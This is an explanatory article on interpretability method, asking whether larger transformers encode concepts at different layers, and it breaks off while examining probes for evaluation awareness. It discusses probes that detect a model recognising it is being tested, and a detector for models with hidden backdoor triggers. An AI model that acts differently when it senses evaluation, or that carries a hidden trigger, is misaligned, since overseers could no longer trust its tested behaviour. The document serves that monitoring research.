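# Does scale change where a transformer encodes a concept, or only how strongly?

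## What does it mean to say that a transformer encodes a concept at a layer?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It passes text through a stack of layers, and at every layer it holds a list of numbers, called activations, for each piece of the text. Researchers can often recover a concept from those numbers, such as whether a statement is true, whether a review is favourable, or whether the prompt is a test (evaluation awareness). To monitor a concept this way, they have to pick a layer to read. Developers release models in several sizes, and the larger ones usually have more layers. A concept may be easier to read in the larger model, readable at a different place in the stack, or both, and the two changes are easy to confuse.

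### The residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector for each one, called the token's embedding. The model keeps one vector per token position, which starts as the embedding. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it. The running total is called the residual stream.

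A layer, or block, has two parts that do this adding. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small feed-forward network, then transforms the vector at each position on its own. In the notation of Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, the update is, in essence:

h(l+1) = h(l) + attention + MLP

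Here h(0) is the embedding, so h(l) is the embedding plus everything the first l layers added. Both parts work on a rescaled copy of the stream, but the formula omits this normalisation step. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, a concept can be present at a layer that did nothing to put it there. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel between layers, in which information persists unless a later layer deletes it. Suppose layer 5 detects a concept and adds 2 units along some direction in the stream. If no later layer adds anything along that direction, the 2 units are still there at layer 20, and a measurement at layer 20 will find the concept even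 though only layer 5 added it. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) traced a mechanism in two language models in which earlier layers write features into small subspaces of the stream and later layers read them.

A concept written into the stream tends to stay readable over many layers, but it can also fade. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components clear out what earlier layers had stored. Csordás and colleagues found that over much of the first half of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, the layers' outputs point against the existing stream, which they interpret as erasing. In the second half, the outputs reinforce it. They also found that the stream grows longer as vectors accumulate, so a fixed 2 units becomes a smaller share of the total.

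### Linear probes, difference of means and AUROC

The standard tool for detecting a concept is the linear probe, a linear classifier or single direction that predicts a label from one layer's activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the technique on image-recognition networks and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, because they measure the network without changing it. In language models, researchers often use the activations at the last token of the prompt. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last position is the only one with access to the whole input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out.

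One of the simplest probes uses the difference-of-means direction, which is the mean activation over prompts that have a property minus the mean over prompts that lack it. A new prompt's score is the dot product of its activation with that direction.

A toy stream with two dimensions is enough to show the procedure. Two test prompts give activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), with mean (4, 2). Two ordinary prompts give (1, 2) and (3, 0), with mean (2, 1). The direction is (4, 2) − (2, 1) = (2, 1). Now score six fresh prompts:

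| Fresh prompt | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Test A | (4, 1) | 9 |
| Test B | (2, 3) | 7 |
| Test C | (1, 1) | 3 |
| Ordinary D | (2, 1) | 5 |
| Ordinary E | (0, 2) | 2 |
| Ordinary F | (1, −1) | 1 |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. There are nine pairs of one test prompt and one ordinary prompt. The test prompt scores higher in eight of them and lower in one, C against D, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every activation by ten leaves it at 0.89. This makes it convenient for comparing models whose activations differ in size and in number of dimensions. The direction does not carry over between such models, so each needs its own probe.

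Real probes of this kind can perform very well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a detector for models with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. Its builders took the difference of means from a few generic question pairs, like "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered yes or no. The resulting direction detected triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99.

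A probe's score measures how easily a linear classifier can pick out a concept from a layer's activations. Alain and Bengio noted that a later layer computes its activations from an earlier layer's, and so cannot contain information about the input that the earlier layer lacked. Yet in ResNet-50, an image classifier, their probes' error fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last, because the network rearranges information it already has into a form that a linear classifier can use. (In a transformer, the argument applies to all token positions together. The last position alone can gain information, because attention brings it in from the others.) A concept does not have to become easier to pick out at every successive layer. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 32 text-embedding tasks and found that some middle layer beat the final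 one in nearly every task.

All of this assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction, which Barez and colleagues treat as a useful approximation with known exceptions. A linear probe will underestimate a concept that the model represents in a curved or scattered way.

### Readable, computed, used

A high AUROC at layer 20 is evidence that a linear probe can read the concept at that layer. It does not show that layer 20 computed the concept or that the model uses the concept there.

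A probe that finds a concept at one layer doesn't show that the layer computed it, because the residual stream carries forward what earlier layers added. Even the first layer where a linear probe scores well is only weak evidence, since earlier layers may hold the information in a form the probe misses. The architecture alone can also make information easier for a probe to read. When Alain and Bengio probed an untrained network on handwritten digits, its random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%, although the network had learned no concept of a digit.

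A probe can detect a property that the model doesn't use. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews this problem and describes an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues, who trained models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example. The property was no help with the task, but probes could still learn to predict it from the models' representations. A probe may also be detecting a different property from the intended one. For example, according to *Beyond Decodability* (2026), a classifier for grammatical category may succeed by detecting which word is present, because the word indicates the category.

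To find out whether a model uses a concept, researchers change its activations as it runs and observe the effect on its later computation or output. Three kinds of such intervention are common.

- Ablation takes something out, either by replacing a component's output with zero or an average, or by subtracting the part of the stream that lies along one direction.
- Activation patching runs the model on one input while substituting, at a chosen point, the activations that it produced on another input.
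- Steering adds a multiple of a direction, often a difference of means, to the stream.

If steering along a direction reliably changes a behaviour, that is evidence that the direction has a causal influence, but it doesn't yet explain the mechanism. The essay *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains one reason for caution. Each layer's output is added to the stream, but that output depends on the stream in a nonlinear way. If a vector is added at layer 10, the stream at layer 30 will generally not differ by that same vector, because the change also alters the outputs of the layers in between. An intervention at one layer therefore tests that layer together with everything downstream of it.

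### Model families and what "scale" bundles together

Comparisons across size usually stay within a model family, a set of models from one developer that share a basic design and a tokenizer and differ mainly in size. This removes some differences between models, but several things can still change together with scale. A larger model has more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). These may come from more layers, a greater width (more dimensions in the residual stream), or both. Developers may also train the larger model on more data.

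Layer count matters most for questions of depth, and it does not simply follow parameter count. The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives these figures for a widely available family of models from Alibaba. The last two columns are calculated from the reported figures.

| Model | Layers | Layer 14 as a fraction of the stack | Layer at the halfway point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 24 | 0.58 | 12 |
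| 1.5B | 28 | 0.50 | 14 |
| 3B | 36 | 0.39 | 18 |
| 7B | 28 | 0.50 | 14 |
| 14B | 48 | 0.29 | 24 |
| 32B | 64 | 0.22 | 32 |
| 72B | 80 | 0.18 | 40 |

The 7B model has fewer layers than the 3B and as many as the 1.5B. Its extra parameters went into width. In Qwen2, the previous generation with the same basic architecture, the 1.5B model has 1,536 dimensions per token and the 7B has 3,584, according to *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024). The dimensions that *Reviser* (2026) lists for the Qwen2.5 7B and 32B models imply that, from the smaller to the larger, the parameters in each layer roughly double, from about 230 to 490 million, and the number of layers more than doubles. A larger model also has fewer layers among the earlier Qwen models that Jin, Yu and colleagues examined in *Exploring Concept Depth* (2024), where the 4B has 40 layers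 and the 7B has 32.

These irregularities help separate the effects of width and layer count, which is impossible in families where the two grow together. If a concept's position depends on layer count, it should differ between the 3B and the 7B in the opposite direction from what a trend in parameter count would predict. If the position differs between the 1.5B and the 7B, layer count cannot be the reason.

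Other things can change with size. The Qwen2.5 models up to 3B use the same matrix to embed tokens and to turn the final vector back into token probabilities, while the models from 7B upwards use two separate matrices. This could affect the first and last layers. The Qwen Team gives a single training data figure for the series, 18 trillion tokens, so dataset size is not an obvious confounder within this family. It is a confounder between generations, since the figure for Qwen2 was 7 trillion.

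### Absolute depth, relative depth and how to count layers

Absolute depth is the layer number, counted from the input. Relative depth is the layer number divided by the number of layers in the model. A concept can have the same absolute depth in two models but a different relative depth, or the reverse. For example, a concept at layer 14 in both Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, and Qwen2.5-32B, which has 64, has a relative depth of 0.50 in the first and 0.22 in the second. If it were instead halfway through both models, it would be 18 layers deeper in the larger one. Studies that compare models of different sizes often plot relative depth for this reason, as Skean and colleagues do.

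Before dividing, one has to know what the layer number means, and conventions vary in ways that are easy to overlook.

Some authors count layers from 0 and others from 1. Jin and colleagues count from 0 and divide by the total, so the last of 32 layers has a relative depth of 31/32 rather than 1. Authors also read the residual stream at different points. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) uses the input to layer l, Barez and colleagues use the state after layer l, and Jin and colleagues read inside the block, between attention and the MLP. Software often returns the embedding along with the layer outputs, and some authors count it as a layer. This is presumably why Jin and colleagues list Qwen-7B with 32 layers and *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* lists it with 33.

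Numbering layers differently by one changes relative depth more in a shallow model than in a deep one, which can create a small false trend with scale. Suppose a concept becomes readable exactly halfway up, after the 12th of 24 blocks in a small model and after the 32nd of 64 in a large one. Counting blocks from 0 gives relative depths of 11/24 = 0.46 and 31/64 = 0.48, so the concept appears to move deeper with scale. The cleanest convention is to label the embeddings layer 0 and the output of the l-th block layer l, so that relative depth runs from 0 to 1 and the halfway point is 0.5 in every model.

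Suppose we measure the AUROC after every layer of each model in a family, using the same concept, labelled prompts and probe recipe throughout. Each model's depth profile is the resulting curve of strength (how well the probe detects the concept) against relative depth. A larger model's curve may be higher, further to the left or right, or both. The question is whether, as models grow, the curve moves sideways by more than the rise in strength alone would produce, and if so, whether the place where the model uses the concept moves too.

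## How can a change of place be told apart from a change of strength?

Reducing depth profiles to a single layer number each makes them easier to compare, but some of these numbers change even when a profile only gets taller.

### Peak, onset and centre of mass

Write s(l) for the strength of a concept at layer l, on some stated score. Three summaries of the curve are useful.

- The peak layer is the l at which s(l) is highest.
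- The onset layer is the smallest l for which s(l) ≥ t, where t is a fixed threshold such as an AUROC of 0.70.
- The centre of mass is the average layer number weighted by strength, Σ l·w(l) / Σ w(l). The weight w(l) is the strength above guessing, which for AUROC is s(l) − 0.5.

The peak layer depends only on the top of the curve, so noise can move it a long way when the top is flat. The onset layer depends on where the curve first crosses a line, so it depends on height. The centre of mass uses every layer, but very different curves can share one. A narrow spike at layer 12 and a flat plateau from layer 0 to layer 24 both have a centre of mass of 12. Subtracting the guessing level also matters, because otherwise a probe that scores 0.5 at every layer has a centre of mass in the middle of the stack, and weak concepts drift towards the middle. (Jin and colleagues use a different summary,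 the "converging point", which depends on how much accuracy changes from one layer to the next.)

### Four hypotheses about the whole curve

Suppose a smaller model A has L_A layers and a larger model B has L_B layers. Let d(l) be the separation at layer l, meaning the distance between the two class means along the probe's direction, divided by the spread within each class. Unlike AUROC, separation has no upper limit, which makes the hypotheses easier to state.

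If only strength changes, the larger model's curve is the smaller model's multiplied by a constant, d_B(l) = a·d_A(l). This applies directly when both models have the same number of layers, like Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B. If the layer counts differ, describing a change of strength also requires an assumption about which positions in the two models correspond.

If the concept stays at the **same absolute depth**, it keeps its layer number, and the additional layers come after it. The formula is again d_B(l) = a·d_A(l), but only for the first L_A layers. We might expect this if a model needs a fixed number of steps to compute the concept, however many layers it has.

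**Proportional stretching.** The concept keeps its relative depth, so d_B(l) = a·d_A(l·L_A/L_B). Plotted against relative depth, the two curves have the same shape.

A concept has **relocated** if no constant a makes the curves match when they are plotted against relative depth. This includes a concept that keeps its layer number in a deeper model, since its relative depth has fallen. That case should be treated separately because we can predict exactly how far the curve should move.

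Suppose a concept peaks at layer 6 of 10 in the smaller model, a relative depth of 0.60, and the larger model has 20 layers. If the concept keeps its absolute depth, it still peaks at layer 6, now a relative depth of 0.30. If its depth stretches proportionally, it peaks at layer 12, still 0.60. A peak at layer 9, or 0.45, would fit neither pattern. The two patterns could also be mixed, for instance if the early layers keep their numbers and only the later ones stretch. The peak alone cannot rule out a mixture, but the rest of the curve might.

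### A toy case in which nothing moves

Consider a model with ten layers, and let the signal g at each layer be 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The separation is a·g, where a is the overall strength. If the probe scores of each class follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the difference between a random positive and a random negative has a mean of a·g and a standard deviation of √2. The chance that this difference is above zero is the AUROC:

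AUROC = Φ(a·g / √2)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table gives the result for three strengths. The last column shows a different model with a = 1, in which the curve is shifted two layers earlier and continues to fall, to 0.6 and 0.5 in the last two layers.

| Layer | g | a = 1 | a = 2 | a = 6 | a = 1, two layers earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
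| 2 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.955 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.9945 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.9997 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.0000 | 0.74 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.0000 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.9999 | 0.69 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.9997 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.9985 | 0.64 |

With a = 1, the AUROC first reaches 0.70 at layer 5. With a = 2 it does so at layer 3, although nothing has moved. The curve that really did move also has its onset at layer 3, so the onset layer cannot distinguish the two cases. The other summaries do better, to varying degrees:

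| Summary | a = 1 | a = 2 | a = 6 | a = 1, two layers earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True peak | 6–7 | 6–7 | 6–7 | 4–5 |
| First layer at or above 0.70 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Last layer at or above 0.70 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Centre of mass, from AUROC | 6.5 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Centre of mass, from separation | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 |

The last layer above the threshold can help tell the two apart. An increase in strength moves the first layer above the threshold earlier and the last one later, whereas a change of place moves both in the same direction. This check only works if the concept fades below the threshold before the top of the model. Because the residual stream carries information forward, many concepts may stay above the threshold through the last layer, leaving no endpoint to compare.

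If we calculate the centre of mass from AUROC, it drifts from 6.5 to 6.0 as strength rises. AUROC cannot go above 1, so once the middle layers are near that limit, only the outer layers can still increase much. Setting the onset threshold at half of each model's own maximum has the same problem. When we measure AUROC above 0.5, the onset moves from layer 4 to 3 to 2 as a goes from 1 to 2 to 6, even though it stays at layer 4 on the separation scale.

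It is therefore better to convert each AUROC to a separation, d = √2·Φ⁻¹(AUROC), and compare those. If only strength has changed, the ratio of the two models' separations is the same at every layer. The separation at a = 2, for example, is twice that at a = 1 at every layer. For the curve that moved, the ratio to the original falls from 4 at layer 1 to about 0.7 at layer 10.

This conversion assumes normally distributed scores and fails when the AUROC is exactly 1. A more basic difficulty is that a larger model might strengthen a concept more in some layers than in others, for example by doubling it in early layers and leaving it unchanged in later ones. This would change the curve's shape, and we could not determine from a probe whether to call the change uneven strengthening or relocation.

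### When every layer is near the ceiling

With a = 6, every layer from 4 onwards has an AUROC above 0.99, so noise mostly determines which layer scores highest in a finite sample. If the test set has 25 prompts of each class, giving 625 pairs, we should expect about 0.2 misordered pairs at layers 5 and 9, and fewer than 0.05 at layers 6 to 8. In most samples, several of these layers will score exactly 1. Software that breaks ties by returning the first maximum will then often report a peak at layer 5, when the true peak is at layers 6 and 7. This makes a stronger concept seem to be encoded earlier, the same false trend that a fixed onset threshold produces.

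Weak signals have noisy peaks too. At an AUROC of 0.76, the standard error with 25 prompts per class is about 0.07, while the true difference between layers 5 and 6 is only 0.05. (Using the same prompts at every layer helps, because much of the error is then shared.)

Perfect scores are common in practice. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) compared probe types on 17 concepts in six language models, with 100 held-out examples for each combination. Logistic regression had an AUROC of exactly 1 in 67% of the combinations, compared with 17% for the difference of means. Its average AUROC was also higher, at 0.998 compared with 0.965. But a probe that scores 1 at several layers is not much use for finding a peak layer.

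One remedy is to use a score that does not saturate, such as the separation. Another is to make the task harder, with shorter or less obvious prompts, until accuracy is below 100% even at the best layer. Every model has to be tested on the same prompts, because if the larger model got harder ones, a difference between models could come from the prompts rather than from size.

### A real case in which the trend depends on the site

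Henry's study illustrates how hard it is to locate a concept, even with full curves. It is an unreplicated preprint by one independent researcher, and its second version, from August 2026, withdraws several claims of the first. It covers 17 concepts, including deception, urgency and negation, in 29 base models (models without chat training) of up to 14 billion parameters. For each concept, language models wrote about 250 pairs of passages. Both passages in a pair are on the same topic, but one expresses the concept and the other is meant not to.

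At every layer, Henry takes the residual stream at the last token and computes a separation score:

S(l) = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋))

The numerator is the distance between the mean activations of the two classes. In the denominator, Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariance matrices within each class, and the trace tr adds up the variance over all dimensions. S can exceed 1, but unlike the separation d in the toy case, it counts the spread in every dimension rather than only along the probe's direction. Suppose the classes differ by 2 units along one direction, and the spread is 1 in each of 100 dimensions. A probe along that direction has an AUROC of 0.92, and S is 2/√100 = 0.2. If a later layer doubles the spread in the other 99 dimensions, the probe still has an AUROC of 0.92, but S falls to 0.1. Two reasonable measures of strength can therefore peak at different layers of the same model.

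The curve S(l) often has more than one peak. Henry's procedure finds each peak that stands out enough and cuts the curve into segments at the low points between them, so every layer belongs to a segment. The 493 combinations of concept and model have an average of 2.21 segments each. Of these combinations, 113 have one segment, 225 have two and the rest have three or more. Henry also defines a "handoff layer" for each segment, which is the first layer after the segment, or the model's last layer if the segment runs to the top.

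Testing whether a concept moves with scale requires choosing which of these sites to follow. The eight Pythia models, from the research group EleutherAI, range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The table gives the average relative depth of the handoff layer in the smallest and largest models, for four choices of site. Henry numbers the blocks from 0, but the last two columns are recalculated with blocks numbered from 1, which adds 1/6 to the figure for the 6-layer model and 1/36 to the figure for the 36-layer one.

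| Site | 70M, as reported | 12B, as reported | 70M, counting from 1 | 12B, counting from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallowest | 0.627 | 0.412 | 0.794 | 0.440 |
| Average of all sites | 0.730 | 0.681 | 0.897 | 0.709 |
| Dominant (highest-scoring segment) | 0.725 | 0.874 | 0.892 | 0.902 |
| Deepest | 0.833 | 0.972 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The same curves from the same models show concepts moving towards the input as the models grow if location is measured by the shallowest site, but towards the output if it is measured by the dominant site. The first version of the paper claimed an uneven but increasing trend in depth across this family. The second version withdraws the claim and attributes the direction of the trend to the choice of site.

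Much of the rising trends in relative depth comes from numbering layers from 0. The deepest segment ends at the last layer by construction, so its end has a relative depth of 5/6 = 0.833 in a 6-layer model and 35/36 = 0.972 in a 36-layer model, which are the reported values. Numbering from 1 removes the deepest segment's rise and shrinks the rise at the dominant site from 0.149 to 0.010.

The fall at the shallowest site remains under the new numbering, but it isn't steady. In order of model size, the eight reported values are 0.627, 0.392, 0.424, 0.588, 0.559, 0.467, 0.331 and 0.412. Without the 70M model, the smallest model is at 0.392 and the largest at 0.412, so the endpoints no longer show a fall. Part of the fall could also come from the segmentation. A 6-layer model has little room for several humps, and when a curve has only one segment, that segment's handoff layer is the last layer.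 If the same curve is split into two segments in a deeper model, the first site will be shallower even if nothing else changes. Henry didn't test how much the results depend on the settings that determine the number of segments.

The handoff layer is also unstable within a single model. When Henry split each concept's passages in half and located the layer separately using each half, the two results agreed in only 55.2% of the combinations tested. A shift of a few layers between two models is therefore hard to interpret, because a different sample of passages can shift the layer within one model.

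### The direction changes along with the depth

A depth profile normally uses a new probe at every layer, so two layers can have equally high scores even if the concept lies along very different directions in each. Henry measured this using the absolute cosine between the difference-of-means directions at the start and end of each segment. The average over all 493 combinations was 0.285, where 1 means the directions lie along the same line and 0 means they are perpendicular.

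Each direction is an estimate, so sampling noise would bring the cosine below 1 even if the true direction stayed the same. In seven models, directions estimated from two independent halves of the data had a cosine of about 0.97, so noise probably explains little of the change. But Henry made this check at the peak layer, where estimates are most reliable, and not at the start of a segment, where they are noisier. Wide segments also have lower cosines, so the average depends partly on how the procedure divides the curve into segments.

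If the direction changes this much, a direction taken from one layer can't represent the concept at every depth. A direction fitted at layer 14 and applied to all the other layers will tend to produce a profile that peaks near layer 14, because it fits best there. Comparing depth profiles between models requires refitting the probe at each layer and scoring it on held-out prompts.

The number of passages needed for a reliable direction also varies between models. In Gemma-2-2B, the directions estimated from the two halves of the data had a cosine of only 0.76. The concepts were still easy to read, since logistic probes trained on one half scored AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.999 on the other. Henry estimates that this model would need about 15 times as many pairs as GPT-2 for an equally stable direction. Using the same number of examples for every model may not give equally precise measurements,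 and a difference in precision can look like a difference in strength.

### Later layers have a built-in advantage

Henry also tested whether the handoff layer is a better place to take a direction from than the peak layer. The test ablates the concept's direction at one layer per segment and measures how much class separation remains at the final layer. Ablating at the handoff layers left less separation than ablating at the peak layers in 341 of the 493 combinations, or 69.2%.

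However, the handoff layer is never earlier than the peak. A later intervention leaves the model fewer layers in which to rebuild the concept before the final measurement, so depth alone could explain the result.

The first control for this compared the handoff layers with a control layer at similar depth, and the handoff layers won in 94.5% of the usable combinations. But it was not a fair comparison. It set an average of 2.57 handoff layers against a single control layer, which it matched in depth only to the shallowest of them. With one control layer matched to each handoff layer, the handoff layers won 263 of 493 comparisons, or 53.3%, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Henry concludes that the original advantage was mostly due to depth, and withdraws the claim that the handoff layer is special. (The match isn't perfect, because no later layer is available for a segment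 that ends at the top of the model. In those cases the control layer came from inside the segment.)

Comparisons between model sizes can go wrong in the same way. If an intervention works best at layer 20 in one model and layer 50 in another, part of the difference may come from how many layers follow the intervention. Measuring at the final layer favours late interventions in both models, but by different amounts.

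### An earlier dispute about layer averages

Researchers had a similar disagreement about BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) reported that its layers handle linguistic tasks in the traditional order, from identifying parts of speech, through analyzing sentence structure, to working out which words refer to the same thing. They supported this with two averages for each task.

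One measure gives a probe a weighted mixture of all the layers, with weights s(l) that add up to 1, and computes the centre of gravity, Σ l·s(l). The other adds the layers one at a time, records the improvement Δ(l) from each, and computes the expected layer, Σ l·Δ(l) / Σ Δ(l). Both gave roughly the same order of tasks but pointed to different parts of the network. In the 24-layer version of BERT, the largest improvements mostly came in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues suggest that shallow clues are enough to resolve easy examples in early layers, while hard examples need later ones. If so, an average over both kinds depends on how many of each the dataset contains.

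For some tasks, the mixing weights were close to uniform across the whole network. Uniform weights have their centre of gravity in the middle, so the average points to a specific layer even though the property has no particular location. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022), Niu, Lu and Penn re-examined the claim and argued that the evidence for such a separation by layer was inconclusive. Interventions had already given results that partly differed from those of probes. When *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed part-of-speech information from BERT's layers, in inputs with the word to be predicted masked, word prediction suffered most around layer 3 and at layer 12, but probes could read that information accurately only towards the last layers.

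### Controls for a claim of relocation

Researchers who claim that a concept has moved should publish the full depth profile for every model, on a scale without a ceiling where possible, and state how they number the layers. Readers can then check whether the result depends on the threshold or on the choice of peak. If a profile has two peaks, researchers should match them between models before reporting that either has moved, and should set the rule for choosing a site before looking at the trend.

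The peak layer also needs an interval, and the bootstrap is a simple way to get one. Each round draws a new sample of prompts with replacement, refits the probe at every layer, and finds the peak. This is repeated perhaps a thousand times. Copies of the same prompt, and both members of a matched pair, should stay on the same side of the train-test split. For an interval on the difference between two models' peak layers, each round should use the same resampled prompts in both models. The result may be a wide interval or two separate clusters of layers, and either is more informative than a single number.

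Resampling prompts measures the uncertainty about each model, but not about the trend across models. A family with seven sizes provides seven data points for that trend, however many concepts one measures in each model. Henry dropped a significance test that had treated the 17 concepts in each model as independent trials, and kept one based on the number of models. Repeating the measurement can also change a model's result. In Pythia-160M, the handoff layer beat the peak layer 59% of the time in the first version but 29% in the second, for no known reason, though both used the same number of passages.

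#### Baselines for surface features

A probe can often do well by recognising words. Tenney and colleagues found that 89% of part-of-speech tags were already correct at layer 0, where the vectors carry no information about context. If test prompts tend to contain the phrase "multiple choice" and ordinary prompts don't, a probe that succeeds from an early layer may only be detecting that phrase.

A good baseline for prompts is the same probe applied to the embeddings averaged over the whole prompt, or a classifier trained on word counts. The embedding at the last position is a worse baseline because it covers only the last token. If every prompt ends with the same token, a probe on that embedding will score exactly 0.5, even when the vocabulary is enough to predict the label. Only the part of the depth profile above the whole-prompt baseline is evidence of something more than vocabulary. A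 word-count classifier gives the same score for every model, so it can serve as a common reference across sizes.

#### Control tasks

A probe can also learn the task itself, especially if it has many adjustable parameters. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. In part-of-speech tagging, a probe gives each word in a sentence one of 45 tags. The control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only predict them by identifying the word and memorising its tag. The proposed measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

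Hewitt and Liang applied this to ELMo, an older language model with two layers that process context. They also tested an untrained network that received ELMo's word embeddings. The results for a linear probe were as follows, in percent, with the control accuracy calculated from the other two columns:

| Representation | Accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
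| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Layer 1 is slightly better than layer 2 on accuracy, but layer 2 is clearly better on selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, which is closer to the embeddings, and that the probe uses it to guess the tag. The choice of score can therefore reverse the order of two layers, even within one model. This did not happen on a second task, which links each word to the word it depends on. There, their simpler probe had a selectivity of 6.7 at layer 1 and 6.2 at layer 2.

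The choice of probe also matters. On layer 1, a small neural network reached 97.3% accuracy, almost the same as the linear probe, but its selectivity was only 4.5 because it memorised the random tags so well. This is a reason to prefer linear probes when comparing layers.

A concept that belongs to a whole prompt needs a different control. If each prompt gets its own random label, nothing a probe learns will carry over to new prompts, and every probe will score about 0.5. The random labels must instead depend on a feature the probe might use, such as the template or the topic. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls of this kind and scores them by AUROC. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's reasoning will succeed, and states from early in the reasoning succeed more often. One control gives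 every state at the same position the same random label, so a probe can predict the label only from the position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The probes beat this second control by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen2.5 7B, so they detect more than position.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks because real language doesn't work like them. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one type of probe was the least selective when measured with control tasks and the most selective by another measure. The paper's explanation is that a representation may contain information that helps with the control task, such as the identity of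 the word, so a high control score is not always due to the probe.

That objection matters when comparing models of different sizes, because a larger model might store word identity differently, which would change its selectivity even if its representation of the concept were the same. Reporting both the real score and the control score at every layer is safer than reporting only the difference. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly one can encode the labels using the representation, so a probe that has to memorise a lot gets a worse score.

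#### Untrained models and several datasets

An untrained model with the same architecture shows how much of a depth profile comes from the architecture and the input. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, the untrained network came within 0.3 points of ELMo's second layer in accuracy, despite having learned nothing about context. A study of scale needs such a baseline at every size to show how much of an apparent rise in strength comes from width alone. Larger models are usually wider, and a probe with more dimensions can fit a small training set more easily. In Henry's comparison, the logistic probes had 400 training examples and at least 2,048 dimensions, so they could fit the training labels perfectly.

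Finally, the same concept should show the same shift in several datasets that share as little wording and formatting as possible. A high probe score can't confirm that a dataset captures the intended concept. Human raters who checked a sample of Henry's passages found that the negative examples for moral valence were often morally bad instead of neutral. The probes still separated the two classes, but they distinguished good from bad rather than moral judgement from its absence. For another concept, exfiltration (unauthorised transfer of data), about 72% of the pairs originally had reversed labels. If the peak layer differs more between datasets in one model than between models on one dataset, the data do not support the claim that the concept moves with scale.

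## Does evaluation awareness move to earlier layers in larger models?

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) makes the most direct claim that a concept changes layers with scale. Manek probed 11 models from three families. In two of the families, the layer where probes best distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones was near the end of the smaller models and much earlier in the largest. In Qwen2.5, for example, that layer is at a relative depth of 0.97 in the 3B model and 0.02 in the 14B model. This is a workshop paper by one independent researcher, and no one has yet replicated the trend.

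Manek was responding to a claim that evaluation awareness grows with model size as a power law. Both studies took their probe from earlier work on a single model, and several doubts about the result come from how that probe works.

### A probe built from answer letters

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, studied Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers. Their main training set contains 203 questions about whether the model is being tested. A typical question asks if the model is aware that it is being evaluated, with the choices (A) Yes and (B) No. Each question appears twice, once with A appended and once with B. At every layer, they took the activation at the answer token and computed the difference between the mean activation for answers that affirm a test and the mean for answers that deny one. They balanced the letters so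 that "A" is the affirming answer about half the time.

A new prompt's score is the average dot product of this direction with the activation at each token. This method therefore applies a direction derived from a single answer letter to every token of a prompt that may contain no such letter.

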